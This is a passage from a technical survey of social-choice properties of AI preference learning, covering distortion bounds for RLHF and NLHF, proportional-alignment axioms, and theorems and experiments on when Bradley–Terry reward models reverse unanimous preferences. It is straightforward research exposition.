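which is (½ + o(1))η, where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as η grows. To judge the size, Gölz and colleagues suppose that people choose their worst response over their best 1% of the time. Then η is 4.6 and the distortion is 2.34.

The upper bound has a short proof. Let U be average utility, L = ¼ the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η the slope of the straight line from σ(0) to σ(η). Since σ flattens out as its argument grows, any two responses satisfy

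$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\eta\,\big(L\,U(x)-\ell\,U(y)\big).$$

A maximal lottery p wins at least half the time against the response y* with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over draws from p therefore gives 0 ≤ L·U(p) − ℓ·U(y*), so U(y*)/U(p) is at most L/ℓ = D(η).

No method has a better worst-case guarantee if each annotator makes only one comparison. The proof extends the two-response example to many responses. A small group values one special response at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at a small positive amount. With the right group sizes, every pair splits evenly, so the special response can't be identified from the data and a guess will almost certainly be wrong. Extra comparisons per annotator might help a method that tracks who made which choice, but they do not improve the worst case for maximal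 lotteries or Borda, which use only the totals.

Maximising a Bradley–Terry reward with free scores is equivalent to choosing the Borda winner. This rule's distortion is at least (1 − o(1))η and at most D(η)², which is of order η². The upper bound is larger because the Borda winner is guaranteed to do well only against an average opponent, so the proof must use the inequality twice, once to compare the winner with that opponent and once to compare that opponent with the best response. At η = 4.6, the upper bound is 5.5.

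These results assume no KL penalty. If the policy may move only a limited distance from the reference model, it should be compared with the best policy within the same limit. By that comparison, NLHF's distortion is still bounded by D(η) for every reference model and every limit, and Gölz and colleagues show that the bound also holds with the usual KL penalty. RLHF does much worse, with distortion that can grow exponentially in η.

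Their example has three responses. Almost everyone values c at 1, a at 1/η and b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b. Nearly all comparisons involve c, and the minority's votes give b a slightly better record against c than a has, so the reward model scores b above a. This ranking does harm because the reference model almost never writes c, so the KL limit leaves the policy a real choice only between a and b, and the policy moves to b. At η = 4.6, a minority of 3.5% is enough to cause this, even though a has six times b's average utility. At η = 10, the ratio of their average utilities can exceed 600.

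The example requires annotators to compare responses that the reference model hardly ever writes. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether RLHF's distortion stays small when the comparisons come from the reference model itself, as they roughly do in many projects. They also show that no function of η bounds RLHF's distortion if the two responses in each pair are correlated rather than drawn independently.

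### What a factor of two means

Without a KL limit, the worst case for reward maximisation is at least about twice as bad as for maximal lotteries when η is large. This is a reason to prefer maximal lotteries if one knows nothing about the population, but it does not show that they give higher average utility in a typical population or in any particular one.

The colour example can go the other way. Suppose the three people who rank blue first value blue at 1, red at 0.9 and green at 0, and the other two value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. With η = 20, blue still beats red and green by majority, so the maximal lottery always returns blue, for an average utility of 0.6. Bradley–Terry ranks red first, with an average utility of 0.94.

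The ratio also depends on where zero is on the utility scale. In the poem example, the even mix is worth 3.5 times as much as x. Adding 1 to every number in the table changes no comparison but lowers the ratio to 1.23. A distortion of two is therefore much more alarming if zero means a useless response than if it means a dull one.

Measured losses can be far below the bound. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. They simulated one comparison per person, which the higher-rated coffee always won unless the ratings were tied. This makes η infinite, so the theory provides no guarantee. They looked at six overlapping groups, including the whole population and groups defined by age and coffee expertise. On average, the best single lottery for the worst-served group was worth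 only 1.28 times as much to that group as the lottery NLHF chose for everyone.

But a uniform lottery over the four coffees did better by this measure, at 1.12. NLHF raised average utility in the whole population while lowering it in several groups. The bound of Gölz and colleagues applies only to the population average, not to the average within each group.

### Fifty-one per cent takes everything

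Suppose 51% of annotators prefer x to y and 49% prefer y to x. The maximal lottery always returns x. Bradley–Terry scores x only 0.04 higher than y, but a model trained on those scores without a KL penalty also always returns x. If two in every hundred annotators switched from x to y, both methods would always return y. Each of these results is SD-efficient, and so is every mixture of x and y, so efficiency does not determine how much weight the 49% should get.

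Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use near-ties like this one to argue for proportional treatment. Their proof includes a starker case, where the winning group is not a majority. Each of ten responses is the favourite of about a tenth of the annotators, who are evenly divided over the other nine. If one response is the favourite of slightly more than a tenth and another of slightly less, the first narrowly beats every other response, and both methods give it all the probability.

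Kim and colleagues propose two axioms. Let w(y) be the share of annotators whose favourite is y. *Population-proportional alignment* requires that π(y) ≥ α·w(y) for every response y, where α is positive but may depend on the profile. At α = 1, the probability of each group's favourite equals the group's share of annotators. *Population-bounded manipulability* limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The probability of the group's favourite must stay below a limit that rises linearly with the group's size and reaches one only if the group is the whole population.

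They list RLHF without a KL penalty and NLHF as Pareto efficient, and prove that both violate the two new axioms, however weak the constants. Their analysis lets each response take any score, so it does not conflict with the reversals that Ge and colleagues found for linear rewards. Their definition of Pareto efficiency is unusually weak. If everyone prefers a to b, it requires only that a be at least as probable as b, so b may still have positive probability. A uniform lottery over the responses in the running profile would satisfy this definition.

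Random dictatorship satisfies both new axioms perfectly, but it needs people's favourites, which cannot be determined from comparisons alone. Two annotators with the rankings x ≻ y ≻ z and z ≻ y ≻ x split evenly on every pair, and so do two with y ≻ x ≻ z and z ≻ x ≻ y. Response y is nobody's favourite in the first population but is the favourite of half the annotators in the second.

Kim and colleagues therefore work with upper limits. If 70% of annotators prefer some response z to y, at most 30% can have y as their favourite. For each response, they take the tightest such limit,

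$$u(y)=\min_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z),$$

and give y the probability u(y) divided by the sum of all the limits. Applied to the poem example, this gives x a probability of 0.4 and each of a, b and c 0.2. With the utilities in the table, everyone expects 0.25, which is better than x alone and worse than the even mix. Each annotator's favourite gets 60% of its proportional share.

Proportionality and majority rule cannot be fully reconciled. In the 51–49 case, a Condorcet-consistent rule must give x all the probability, but any positive α requires giving some to y. The method therefore has an adjustable parameter that shifts probability towards the responses with the highest limits. At its extreme setting, the method returns a Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

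The experiments show this trade-off. With 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF and NLHF won 78% and 77% of comparisons against a randomly chosen film, but α was zero for both. The proportional method won 60%, with α = 0.49. The win rate favors RLHF because the Borda score measures exactly how often an option beats a random opponent.

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, and compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. With ten colours and 1,000 simulated annotators, their method raised α from zero to 0.09 but lowered the win rate against the original model from 86% to 62%. On more realistic instructions, with GPT-4.1 as the annotator, α rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for groups that differed in preferred style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for groups that differed in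 expertise. The win rate fell by less than one percentage point in each case. These estimates are noisy because GPT-4.1 also had to judge which group each response suited.

The axiom counts only first choices, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A model could satisfy it without ever giving the mixed response to the poem, even though everyone ranks that response second. The axiom also gives a tenth of the annotators a claim to some of the model's answers, even if the other nine tenths think that group's favourite is false or dangerous. This makes proportionality harder to defend for facts than for tone.

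### Several responses or several rewards

A model that can offer several responses can serve both the 51% and the 49%. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) let the model draw k responses and let the user pick one. They measure how often a random user finds at least one of the k as good as a single response from a rival model. NLHF may not benefit from the extra responses. If it always writes x, the 49% who prefer y are still better served by a rival that always writes y, however many copies of x they see. Cai and Zheng show that a different game, with k + 1 players, yields a policy that wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time, and that no method can guarantee more. This guarantee is 50% with one response and 90% with nine.

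In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) keep reward models but train several, each with a weight. The collection is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the rewards that rank x above y equals the share of annotators who prefer x. In the 51–49 case, a reward with weight 0.51 would favour x and one with weight 0.49 would favour y. A developer can then train a separate policy on each reward and either show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or draw a policy at random by weight.

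Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally intractable in general, but a small one can come close. Some collection of on the order of 1/ε rewards achieves an average squared error of ε, whatever the number of annotators. In tests on four datasets, two to four rewards often matched annotators' shares better than any single ranking could. A single ranking is a fairly weak baseline, because it puts all the weight in every pair on one side, while a Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60–40 split.

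### Efficiency as a minimum

Defenders of Pareto efficiency can accept nearly all of this. The condition is meant only to exclude decisions that everybody has reason to reject, and it leaves the choice among the rest to other principles. Always choosing one annotator's favourite is also efficient, for example, but that doesn't justify doing it. Kim and colleagues themselves count Pareto efficiency among the basic axioms their method should satisfy. Gölz and colleagues treat average utility similarly, as necessary but not sufficient.

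Pareto efficiency still matters as a minimum, because methods designed for fairness can fail to meet it. The four annotators in the earlier example all prefer a coin toss between e and f to one between g and h. Two of them like e best and two like f best, so a proportional method would return each half the time. The method of Kim and colleagues gives e and f a third each and g and h a sixth each. It never returns a response that another beats unanimously, since the limit for such a response is zero, but here all four annotators would gain if the probability of g and h went to e and f. The method is therefore ex post efficient but not SD-efficient.

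Pairwise calibration can fail in the same way. Suppose the rewards ranking e ≻ f ≻ g ≻ h and f ≻ e ≻ h ≻ g have weight 3/8 each, and those ranking g ≻ h ≻ e ≻ f and h ≻ g ≻ f ≻ e have weight 1/8 each. These weights match the four annotators' shares on every pair, but a model that draws a reward by weight and gives its top response will answer g or h a quarter of the time, though neither is any annotator's favourite. Comparisons alone cannot rule this out. If annotators also named their favourite of the four responses, random dictatorship could give e and f probability 1/2 each, and this lottery is proportional and SD-efficient.

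## Do larger reward models or better comparison data prevent the reversals?

With balanced comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model with free scores respects every unanimous preference, while a linear one can reverse some. A real reward model has billions of weights, so it can fit far more patterns than a weighted sum of fixed features, but unlike a model with free scores, it must use the same weights for every response. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether a more flexible reward model or better comparison data would prevent the reversals.

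### Counting weights

A linear reward with n features can give any scores to n + 1 responses in general position, meaning that the feature differences between one response and each of the others are linearly independent. Bradley–Terry then behaves exactly as it does when the scores are unconstrained. Nasipuri and colleagues note that with more than n + 1 responses, a linear reward cannot produce some rankings. With 4,096 features, the limit is 4,097 responses, far more than anyone ranks for one prompt.

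But a reward model uses the same weights for every prompt. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at least four responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which leaves at least 99,000 reward differences to set. A linear reward on 4,096 frozen features can't set them independently. A network with seven billion trainable weights perhaps could, but engineers usually stop training after about one pass over the data so that the network doesn't memorise it. Memorising the scores for these responses also wouldn't ensure that the network correctly scores new responses from the language model.

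### Polynomial rewards

Theorem 1 of Hollender and Kraiczy shows that reward models can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency even when rewards are polynomials in the features, up to any fixed degree d. For each d, there are d(d + 1) + 2 responses and three annotators for which the best-fitting polynomial violates both. The theorem holds for every loss that is strictly convex, differentiable, bounded below and increasing at zero, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

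For quadratics, this means eight responses. Call the two features length and warmth again. Two annotators care only about length and prefer more of it, and the third cares only about warmth. Following the recipe in the proof for the Bradley–Terry loss gives these positions, rounded to two decimals:

| response | length | warmth | fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | δ | δ | about −2δ |
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
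| **2** | 1.27 | −1.54 | 0.27 |
| **3** | 1.44 | −1.89 | 0.44 |
| **4** | 1.62 | −2.24 | 0.62 |
| **5** | 2.79 | −3.58 | 0.79 |
| **6** | 2.97 | −3.94 | 0.97 |
| **7** | 3.16 | −4.31 | 1.16 |

Response 0 is nearly identical to response 1 but slightly longer and warmer, so all three annotators prefer it. They split two to one on every other pair.

The proof starts with the case where δ is zero, so responses 0 and 1 coincide and must tie. It derives the best-fitting scores under that restriction alone, then places responses 2 to 7 so that each one's score equals minus its length minus its warmth. No reward can therefore fit better than this formula.

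No other quadratic fits equally well. If one did, the difference between the two would be a quadratic equal to zero at all seven points. Responses 2, 3 and 4 lie on one line, and 5, 6 and 7 on a parallel line. A quadratic with three zeros on a line is zero along the whole line, so the difference must be a constant multiple of the product of the two lines' equations. That product isn't zero at response 1, so the constant is zero and the two quadratics are the same.

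The fitted reward penalises both length and warmth, although nobody in this population dislikes either. This happens because the longer responses in this list, which the majority prefers, are also much colder, so coldness predicts winning. By a continuity argument, the fit barely changes when δ is slightly above zero, and response 0 then scores about 2δ below response 1. Free scores would put response 0 at least half a point above response 1.

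For degree d, the same proof uses d + 1 responses on each of d parallel lines, plus the pair of near-copies. The two annotators who like length form a majority, so their ranking is the majority ranking, and the reversal also violates pairwise majority consistency.

### Neural networks

Theorem 3 shows that Pareto optimality can also fail in small neural networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit (a ReLU) computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. For every width of at least two, there is a limit on the size of the weights under which some set of responses and three annotators produce a reversal.

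With two features, each hidden unit switches on along a line, so d units cut the plane into at most 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 regions, and the network is linear within each. The proof arranges the responses in d blocks, each with three times as many responses as there are regions. At least three responses from each block must share a region, and since no three lie on a line, their optimal scores fix the network's slope there. Together, the blocks fully determine the network near the two near-copies, where it slopes the wrong way.

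This takes 27 responses for a network of width 2 and about 1.5 million for width 100, though smaller examples may exist. The proof limits the weights so that the continuity argument works. Any larger limit also works, but the near-copies may then have to be closer together.

Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to networks of any fixed depth and width on frozen features, and to transformers of fixed architecture, but nobody has proved either extension.

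### Some bad dataset for every model

Both theorems fix the size of the model first and then construct a dataset that causes a reversal in models of that size, so neither gives a single dataset that does this for every model. A cubic, for example, can give the eight responses above any scores, so it would rank response 0 above response 1. Causing a reversal in cubics requires a new list of responses, and the proof uses one with fourteen. For any finite list of distinct responses, a large enough polynomial or network can give each response any score, independently of the others.

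The theorems also don't show that typical datasets cause reversals. The proofs choose the position of every response to force a reversal, and they don't establish how close the near-copies must be. In the linear example with c and c′, the fit reversed only very close copies, by a tiny margin. If larger models fail only on pairs that no annotator could tell apart, the failures hardly matter.

Sun, Shen and Ton prove that, with enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to a network's features converges to the true reward, up to a constant. The proof assumes that a true reward exists and that differences in it explain all the preference shares. When annotators want different things, as in the running profile, there may be no such reward for the fit to converge to. Finite scores also cannot reproduce a unanimous preference exactly.

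Fine-tuning the whole network also changes the features, which both theorems hold fixed. In principle, training could separate two near-copies enough to prevent a reversal. But *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that such pairs produce a weak training signal in reward models built on small open language models. Among pairs for which the model's prediction was equally wrong, the closer two responses were in the network's last layer, the less the pair changed the weights. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the closest pairs and the weakest effects were in reasoning, where a pair might be a correct program and a copy with one fatal bug.

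This mechanism also produces the linear reversals, and the finding is evidence that full fine-tuning doesn't remove it. But a weak update slows learning without necessarily changing the final result, so the measurement doesn't show that a fully trained model would reverse a unanimous preference.

### Directions and lengths

The other approach is to leave the reward linear and change the comparisons. If annotators' rewards are linear, the direction of a pair's feature difference determines who prefers which response, and its length only affects how much the pair influences the fit. This allows a stronger requirement than ranking the listed responses correctly. Hollender and Kraiczy call a reward Pareto optimal over the whole space if it agrees with the annotators in every direction they all prefer, including directions absent from the data. This holds exactly when the fitted weights are a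 sum of non-negative multiples of the annotators' weights, with at least one multiple positive.

Theorem 4 guarantees that no reversals occur if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and all have the same length, and at least two annotators have weights that point in different directions. The theorem covers any convex, nondecreasing, differentiable loss that is bounded below and increasing at zero.

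For Bradley–Terry there is a short derivation. The identity

$$\log(1+e^{-t})=\tfrac12\Big[\log(1+e^{-t})+\log(1+e^{t})\Big]-\tfrac t2$$

splits the loss into a part that ignores which response won and a part that is linear in the reward difference t. Under uniform coverage the first part depends only on the length of θ, so the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=G(\|\theta\|)-k\Big\langle \theta,\;\sum_i \frac{\theta_i}{\|\theta_i\|}\Big\rangle,\qquad k>0,$$

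where θ_i are annotator i's weights. The best θ of any given length points along the sum of the annotators' directions, which respects every unanimous preference.

For other losses, the proof uses symmetry. With uniform data, each annotator's share of the loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's weights, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. If θ got a unanimous direction wrong, turning it towards that direction would reduce its angle to every annotator's weights. Every annotator's share of the loss would fall, so θ could not have been the best fit.

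In the earlier linear example, a reward fitted to uniform comparisons, rather than to comparisons of the four responses, points along (−0.04, 0.60), almost entirely towards warmth. It now ranks c′ above c, as every annotator does, but it also ranks b above a, although two thirds of annotators prefer a.

That is a failure of pairwise majority consistency, and Theorem 5 shows that such failures can still occur under uniform coverage for any strictly convex loss of this kind. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable here. Suppose 51% of annotators care only about length and 49% only about warmth. The axiom requires the reward to ignore warmth completely, but after a small shift in numbers it would require the reward to ignore length instead. Bradley–Terry would weight length and warmth 51 to 49. That compromise seems more sensible for a reward that is supposed to balance several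 principles.

The guarantees can fail when comparisons differ in length, even if their directions are uniform. In the abstract of an earlier version, Hollender and Kraiczy described uniform coverage as enough to recover the guarantees exactly. The November 2026 version adds a counterexample, whose proof they completed with GPT-6. For example, suppose 55% of annotators value two features equally, and the other 45% have weights 0.14 degrees away from the exact opposite. If comparisons along the second feature are 20% longer than those along the first, the fitted weights are about (0.168, 0.161). This slight tilt towards the first feature is enough to reverse the few preferences that the two groups share. Those preferences all lie within a wedge of 0.14 degrees, so the groups would rarely notice the reversals.

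The feature differences can vary in length, as long as they do so in the same way in every direction and for every annotator. They also don't have to be uniform in the network's own coordinates. Stretching the feature space changes nobody's preferences, so if some linear stretching makes the cloud of feature differences round, the theorem applies in the stretched space and unanimity is preserved in the original one. A multivariate normal distribution meets this condition, whatever its correlations. Real comparisons mix coding problems with requests for sympathy, and may not form such a cloud in any coordinates.

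### What better data would require

The effect of unequal lengths is easy to remove by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. In the example with c and c′, this changes the fitted weights from (0.33, 0.21) to about (−0.27, 1.94) and puts c′ above c. But the directions of the differences can still cause a reversal, which returns even with equal lengths if annotators compare c′ with c less than about a twentieth as often as the other pairs.

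Xie and colleagues' method, NormBT, instead multiplies each pair's loss by a weight inversely proportional to the distance between the two responses in the last layer. They trained reward models on 80,000 comparisons and report gains of more than 5% on RewardBench's reasoning category. The two corrections differ because NormBT's predicted probability still depends on the raw difference in reward, which is always small for near-copies, so the pair continues to influence the fit. In the same example, with features frozen, NormBT's weighting gives about (−2.8, 5.9). It ranks c′ above c, but it also predicts that 94% of annotators prefer b to a, when only a third do. This case is extreme, because c and c′ are more than a hundred times closer together than the other responses. Still, it suggests caution with datasets full of paraphrases, where annotators' choices between near-copies may be little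 more than noise.

Directions are much harder to balance. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest examining the normalised feature differences with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applies this technique to reward models and obtains 2,048 perpendicular directions for Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. If some directions are rare, one can give their comparisons more weight, but reweighting cannot add directions that are missing from the data. Weighting a few comparisons heavily would also make the fit depend on a few annotators' judgements.

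The remaining option is to collect comparisons in the missing directions. This is most realistic when written principles serve as the annotators. But someone has to find two responses that differ in the required way, and for some directions in the feature space, no one could write such a pair. No one has yet bounded how many comparisons would be enough. And if engineers fine-tune the whole network, the features change during training, so a dataset that was balanced at the start may not be at the end.

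A more fundamental problem is defining "balanced", because rescaling a feature changes which datasets count as uniform. Hollender and Kraiczy themselves ask whether the feature space has any meaningful standard to balance against. Halpern and colleagues similarly note that the weights that protect a reward model from near-duplicates depend on a prior choice of features and distance. Balancing also gives less weight to the comparisons that resemble what users actually ask.

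### Can features be too rich?

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that richer features have a drawback as well as advantages. In their setting, the features φ may be coarse, but the reward can be any function of them, so the only restriction is that responses with the same features get the same score. Annotators have their own utilities and make noisy Bradley–Terry choices.

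Let P be the true preference share for a pair, and P_φ its average over all pairs that φ can't distinguish from it. The excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a model that knows every share exactly, splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^*=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,P_\phi\big)}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r)\big)}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

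Here Δr is the difference in reward. The first part measures the differences that the features fail to distinguish, and the second measures how badly the scores fit the shares that the features can still distinguish.

By the main theorem, the excess loss is at least 2e + ½ℓ²C for any reward whose predicted shares are no more lopsided than P_φ. Here e is the mean squared difference between P and P_φ. C is the probability that three random responses form a majority cycle in which every majority share is at least ½ + δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided majority. The factor ℓ is log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). Adding features lowers e but raises a lower bound on C, because more cycles become visible.

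The smallest example has three responses with binary features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two-to-one majorities that form a cycle. With only the first feature, the first and third responses look identical and the averaged shares are all one half. The excess loss is 0.038 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. With both features, all three responses can be told apart, and the best scores are all equal. The excess loss is still 0.038, but all of it is now agreement cost. The theorem's bound in this case is 0.012.

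So the extra feature moved loss from one part to the other without increasing the total. With an exact fit, adding a feature never raises the lowest achievable loss, because a reward that ignores the feature is still available. Dong and colleagues tested synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot responses, using frozen sentence encoders for the real datasets. In each, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose with the number of dimensions, as predicted. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. If the larger set of features contains the smaller, the rise in the total beyond that point must come from imperfect fitting. Part of it may come from their scores for direct preference optimisation, which they took from a fixed policy and did not refit at each dimension.

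They also study repeated training, in which each round fits a reward and then shifts probability towards high-scoring responses. Neither e nor the probability of cycles has to fall from one round to the next, and the process stops only when all remaining responses have the same reward. They call this end state degenerate, but it includes a model that always gives its top-scoring response.

A reward can have an agreement cost without reversing a unanimous preference. The running profile has a cycle, so every reward has this cost, but free scores still correctly rank a above b. Coarse features are the greater danger to unanimity. If we add a fifth response z that all three annotators rank last, and the features can't distinguish it from a, then a and z share a score. Because of z's defeats, that score falls below b's, although everyone prefers a to b. Features that distinguished a from z would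 prevent this, so the finer representation is better for Pareto optimality.

### A test for a fully trained reward model

No theorem yet shows whether a fully fine-tuned transformer behaves like free scores, but an experiment could. It would need annotators whose preferences are known on every pair, so written principles are the natural choice. A judge model could apply three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to a large set of pairs that includes many near-copies. We would then know exactly which pairs get the same ranking under all three.

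An experiment would have to separate ordinary mistakes from failures of aggregation. One could train a reward model on each principle alone and another on all three together. If each single-principle model ranks a unanimous pair correctly and the combined model reverses it, disagreement elsewhere in the data is the likely cause. Some of the unanimous pairs should be kept out of training, since a large model might memorise the ones it was trained on.

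If reversals depend on model size, they should disappear as the model grows and the data stay fixed. If shared weights are the lasting problem, reversals should return as the data grow and the model stays fixed, mostly on pairs whose feature differences are small or rare, and balancing the comparisons should reduce them. Repeating each run with a different random seed would show whether the effect is large enough to matter. If the combined model reverses only pairs whose order changes between seeds, it is close enough to free scores for practical purposes.

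## How often do reward models reverse agreed preferences in real data?

Nasipuri and colleagues counted such reversals in rankings that Google DeepMind collected for the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements to help people with different views find common ground. In each group, five people ranked four statements on one question. For a sample of 500 questions, a linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the preferences that all five people shared and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. The best method that Nasipuri and colleagues propose reversed 0.44% and 1.72%, respectively.

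These percentages imply that about a quarter of the 3,000 pairs were unanimous. Bradley–Terry therefore reversed about 17 unanimous preferences, or one for every thirty questions, and the best method reversed about three.

### Corrections for single responses

The proposed method gives each response x its own correction ε_x, called slack, so that its reward becomes ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩ + ε_x. With enough slack, a reward can produce any ranking. A linear program chooses the weights and the slack together:

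$$\min_{\theta,\varepsilon,u}\;\sum_x|\varepsilon_x|+\lambda\sum_{(x,y)}u_{xy}$$

subject to

$$\langle\theta,\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rangle+\varepsilon_x-\varepsilon_y\ge\eta,\qquad u_{xy}\ge\max\{0,\;\eta-\langle\theta,\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rangle\},\qquad |\theta_j|\le 1.$$

The pairs (x, y) are those where a majority prefers x to y. The first constraint requires x's reward to exceed y's by at least η, which is 0.00001 in the experiments. u_xy is how far the linear part alone falls short of that margin, and λ is the weight of the penalty for that shortfall.

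No reward can satisfy majority preferences that form a cycle, so Nasipuri and colleagues rank the responses by how many others beat them, fewest first, and drop every majority preference that contradicts this order. In the running profile, a and d each lose to one response, while b and c each lose to two. If ties are broken to give the order d, a, b, c, only the majority preference for c over d contradicts it. The order never contradicts a unanimous preference, for the same reason that Copeland's rule respects unanimity.

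Slack can't help score a response that nobody has ranked, so Nasipuri and colleagues discard the slack after fitting and test the linear part alone. This is why the program also penalises u. Suppose a single annotator ranks four responses whose only feature takes the values −1, −2, 60 and −3, from best to worst. Minimising slack alone gives the feature a small negative weight, and the linear part then reverses four of the six preferences. With λ = 30, the weight is positive and the linear part reverses two, the fewest possible.

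The total slack also shows how much of the rankings the features do not explain. With all weights at zero, one ranking of four statements needs slack of 4η, which comes to 0.02 for 500 questions. The version that minimises only slack needed 0.002 with all 768 features, and 0.013 after principal component analysis reduced them to 150.

### What the 2.24% measures

The features came from a frozen sentence encoder, so the test provides little evidence about networks whose features change during training. The results also depend heavily on the number of features. The table shows the percentage of preferences reversed on 500 questions. "Linear program" refers to the version that penalizes u.

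| features | unanimous, Bradley–Terry | unanimous, linear program | other majorities, Bradley–Terry | other majorities, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | 8.34 | 9.26 | 31.40 | 28.17 |
| **250** | 6.29 | 8.04 | 29.69 | 24.73 |
| **500** | 3.34 | 5.07 | 26.35 | 16.12 |
| **768** | 2.24 | 0.44 | 22.71 | 1.72 |

With 500 features or fewer, Bradley–Terry reverses fewer unanimous preferences than the program designed to protect them. Its loss counts all five votes, so a unanimous pair affects the weights more than a pair split three to two, whereas the program penalizes reversing either pair equally. The program could easily be changed to penalize reversing unanimous pairs more.

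The program's rates in the last row are low partly because it can adjust 768 weights to fit the data. The 500 rankings contain 1,500 independent differences in reward, only about twice the number of weights. Nasipuri and colleagues describe no held-out pairs, so the rates seem to measure how well each method fits its own data. The rates may be much higher on new statements.

Competition from the disputed pairs, the mechanism behind the theorem of Ge and colleagues, probably caused Bradley–Terry's 17 reversals, rather than a shortage of features. With nothing else to fit, 768 weights could normally rank all of the roughly 750 unanimous pairs correctly. Free scores would have reversed none, because each person ranked all four statements.

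The fitting procedure may also have caused some of the reversals. The Bradley–Terry solver ran for at most 100 iterations, and every weight had to lie between −1 and 1. That range hardly restricts the linear program, which needs leads of only 0.00001, but Bradley–Terry needs a lead of 0.41 to match a three-to-two split and a larger one for a unanimous pair. A limit on the weights can cause reversals even when no one disagrees.

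Five people are also a small group. If 80% of a population prefers x to y, five people drawn at random will all prefer x about a third of the time, so some of the 17 reversals may concern pairs on which a larger group would disagree. Nasipuri and colleagues also do not report the size of the reversals, which could all be as small as the gap of 0.0012 in the earlier example with c and c′.

Their synthetic tests give some support to the idea that disagreement causes the reversals. They drew the rankings of 11 voters at random around a common linear ranking of 50 responses with 25 features. Bradley–Terry reversed more preferences than the linear programs, and the difference grew as the voters' rankings spread out. But rankings that spread out at random also become less linear, so the tests don't separate the effect of disagreement from that of lacking suitable features.

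### Fully trained reward models

The evidence for larger models is less direct. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on two datasets, MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). Annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences.

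The reward models were about as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels assigned an average probability of 0.79 to the response it scored higher. This average measures only the model's confidence, so a model that reversed every agreed preference could get the same result.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The models agreed with 66% of individual labels in MultiPref and 68% in HelpSteer2. No model could reach 100% on this test, because any prediction on a pair that annotators split three to one contradicts at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for unanimous pairs, so these results don't measure how often the models reverse agreed preferences.

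A judge model gives a rough idea of how large ordinary error can be. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had a language model and five people each rate responses in conversations. The model's two-way verdict matched the human verdict 93% of the time when all five people agreed, and 80% of the time when only three or four did. A judge model follows instructions and isn't fitted to the raters' votes, so the way those votes were combined can't explain the 7% mismatch in unanimous cases. Ordinary error might therefore be enough to explain a reward model reversing 7% of unanimous preferences.

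One can also keep the pairs fixed and change how the votes enter the loss. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley–Terry models based on Llama 3.2 3B either on vote shares or on majority labels, then tested them on RewardBench, where one response in each pair is meant to be clearly better:

| training data | vote shares | majority labels |
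|---|---|---|
| **MultiPref** | 71.7% correct | 75.9% correct |
| **HelpSteer3** | 79.4% correct | 77.7% correct |

The change raised accuracy on one dataset and lowered it on the other, by two to four points, and every model still got more than a fifth of the pairs wrong. With shared weights, both kinds of label can lead to reversals, so this isn't a clean test of aggregation, but it suggests that ordinary error is the larger problem in models of this size. Stronger models make fewer such errors. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the best reward models already exceeded 95% on RewardBench, though their own best model, built on a 70-billion-parameter network, reached only 82% on the harder RM-Bench.

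None of these studies separates reversals caused by disagreement from ordinary mistakes. A first attempt could use existing datasets to train one reward model on a mix of agreed and disputed pairs and another on the same number of agreed pairs, then test both on unseen unanimous pairs. If disputed pairs cause reversals, the second model should make fewer errors. But agreed pairs also tend to have cleaner labels, which would help the second model either way. The test with written principles from the previous section avoids this problem.

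### How often annotators agree

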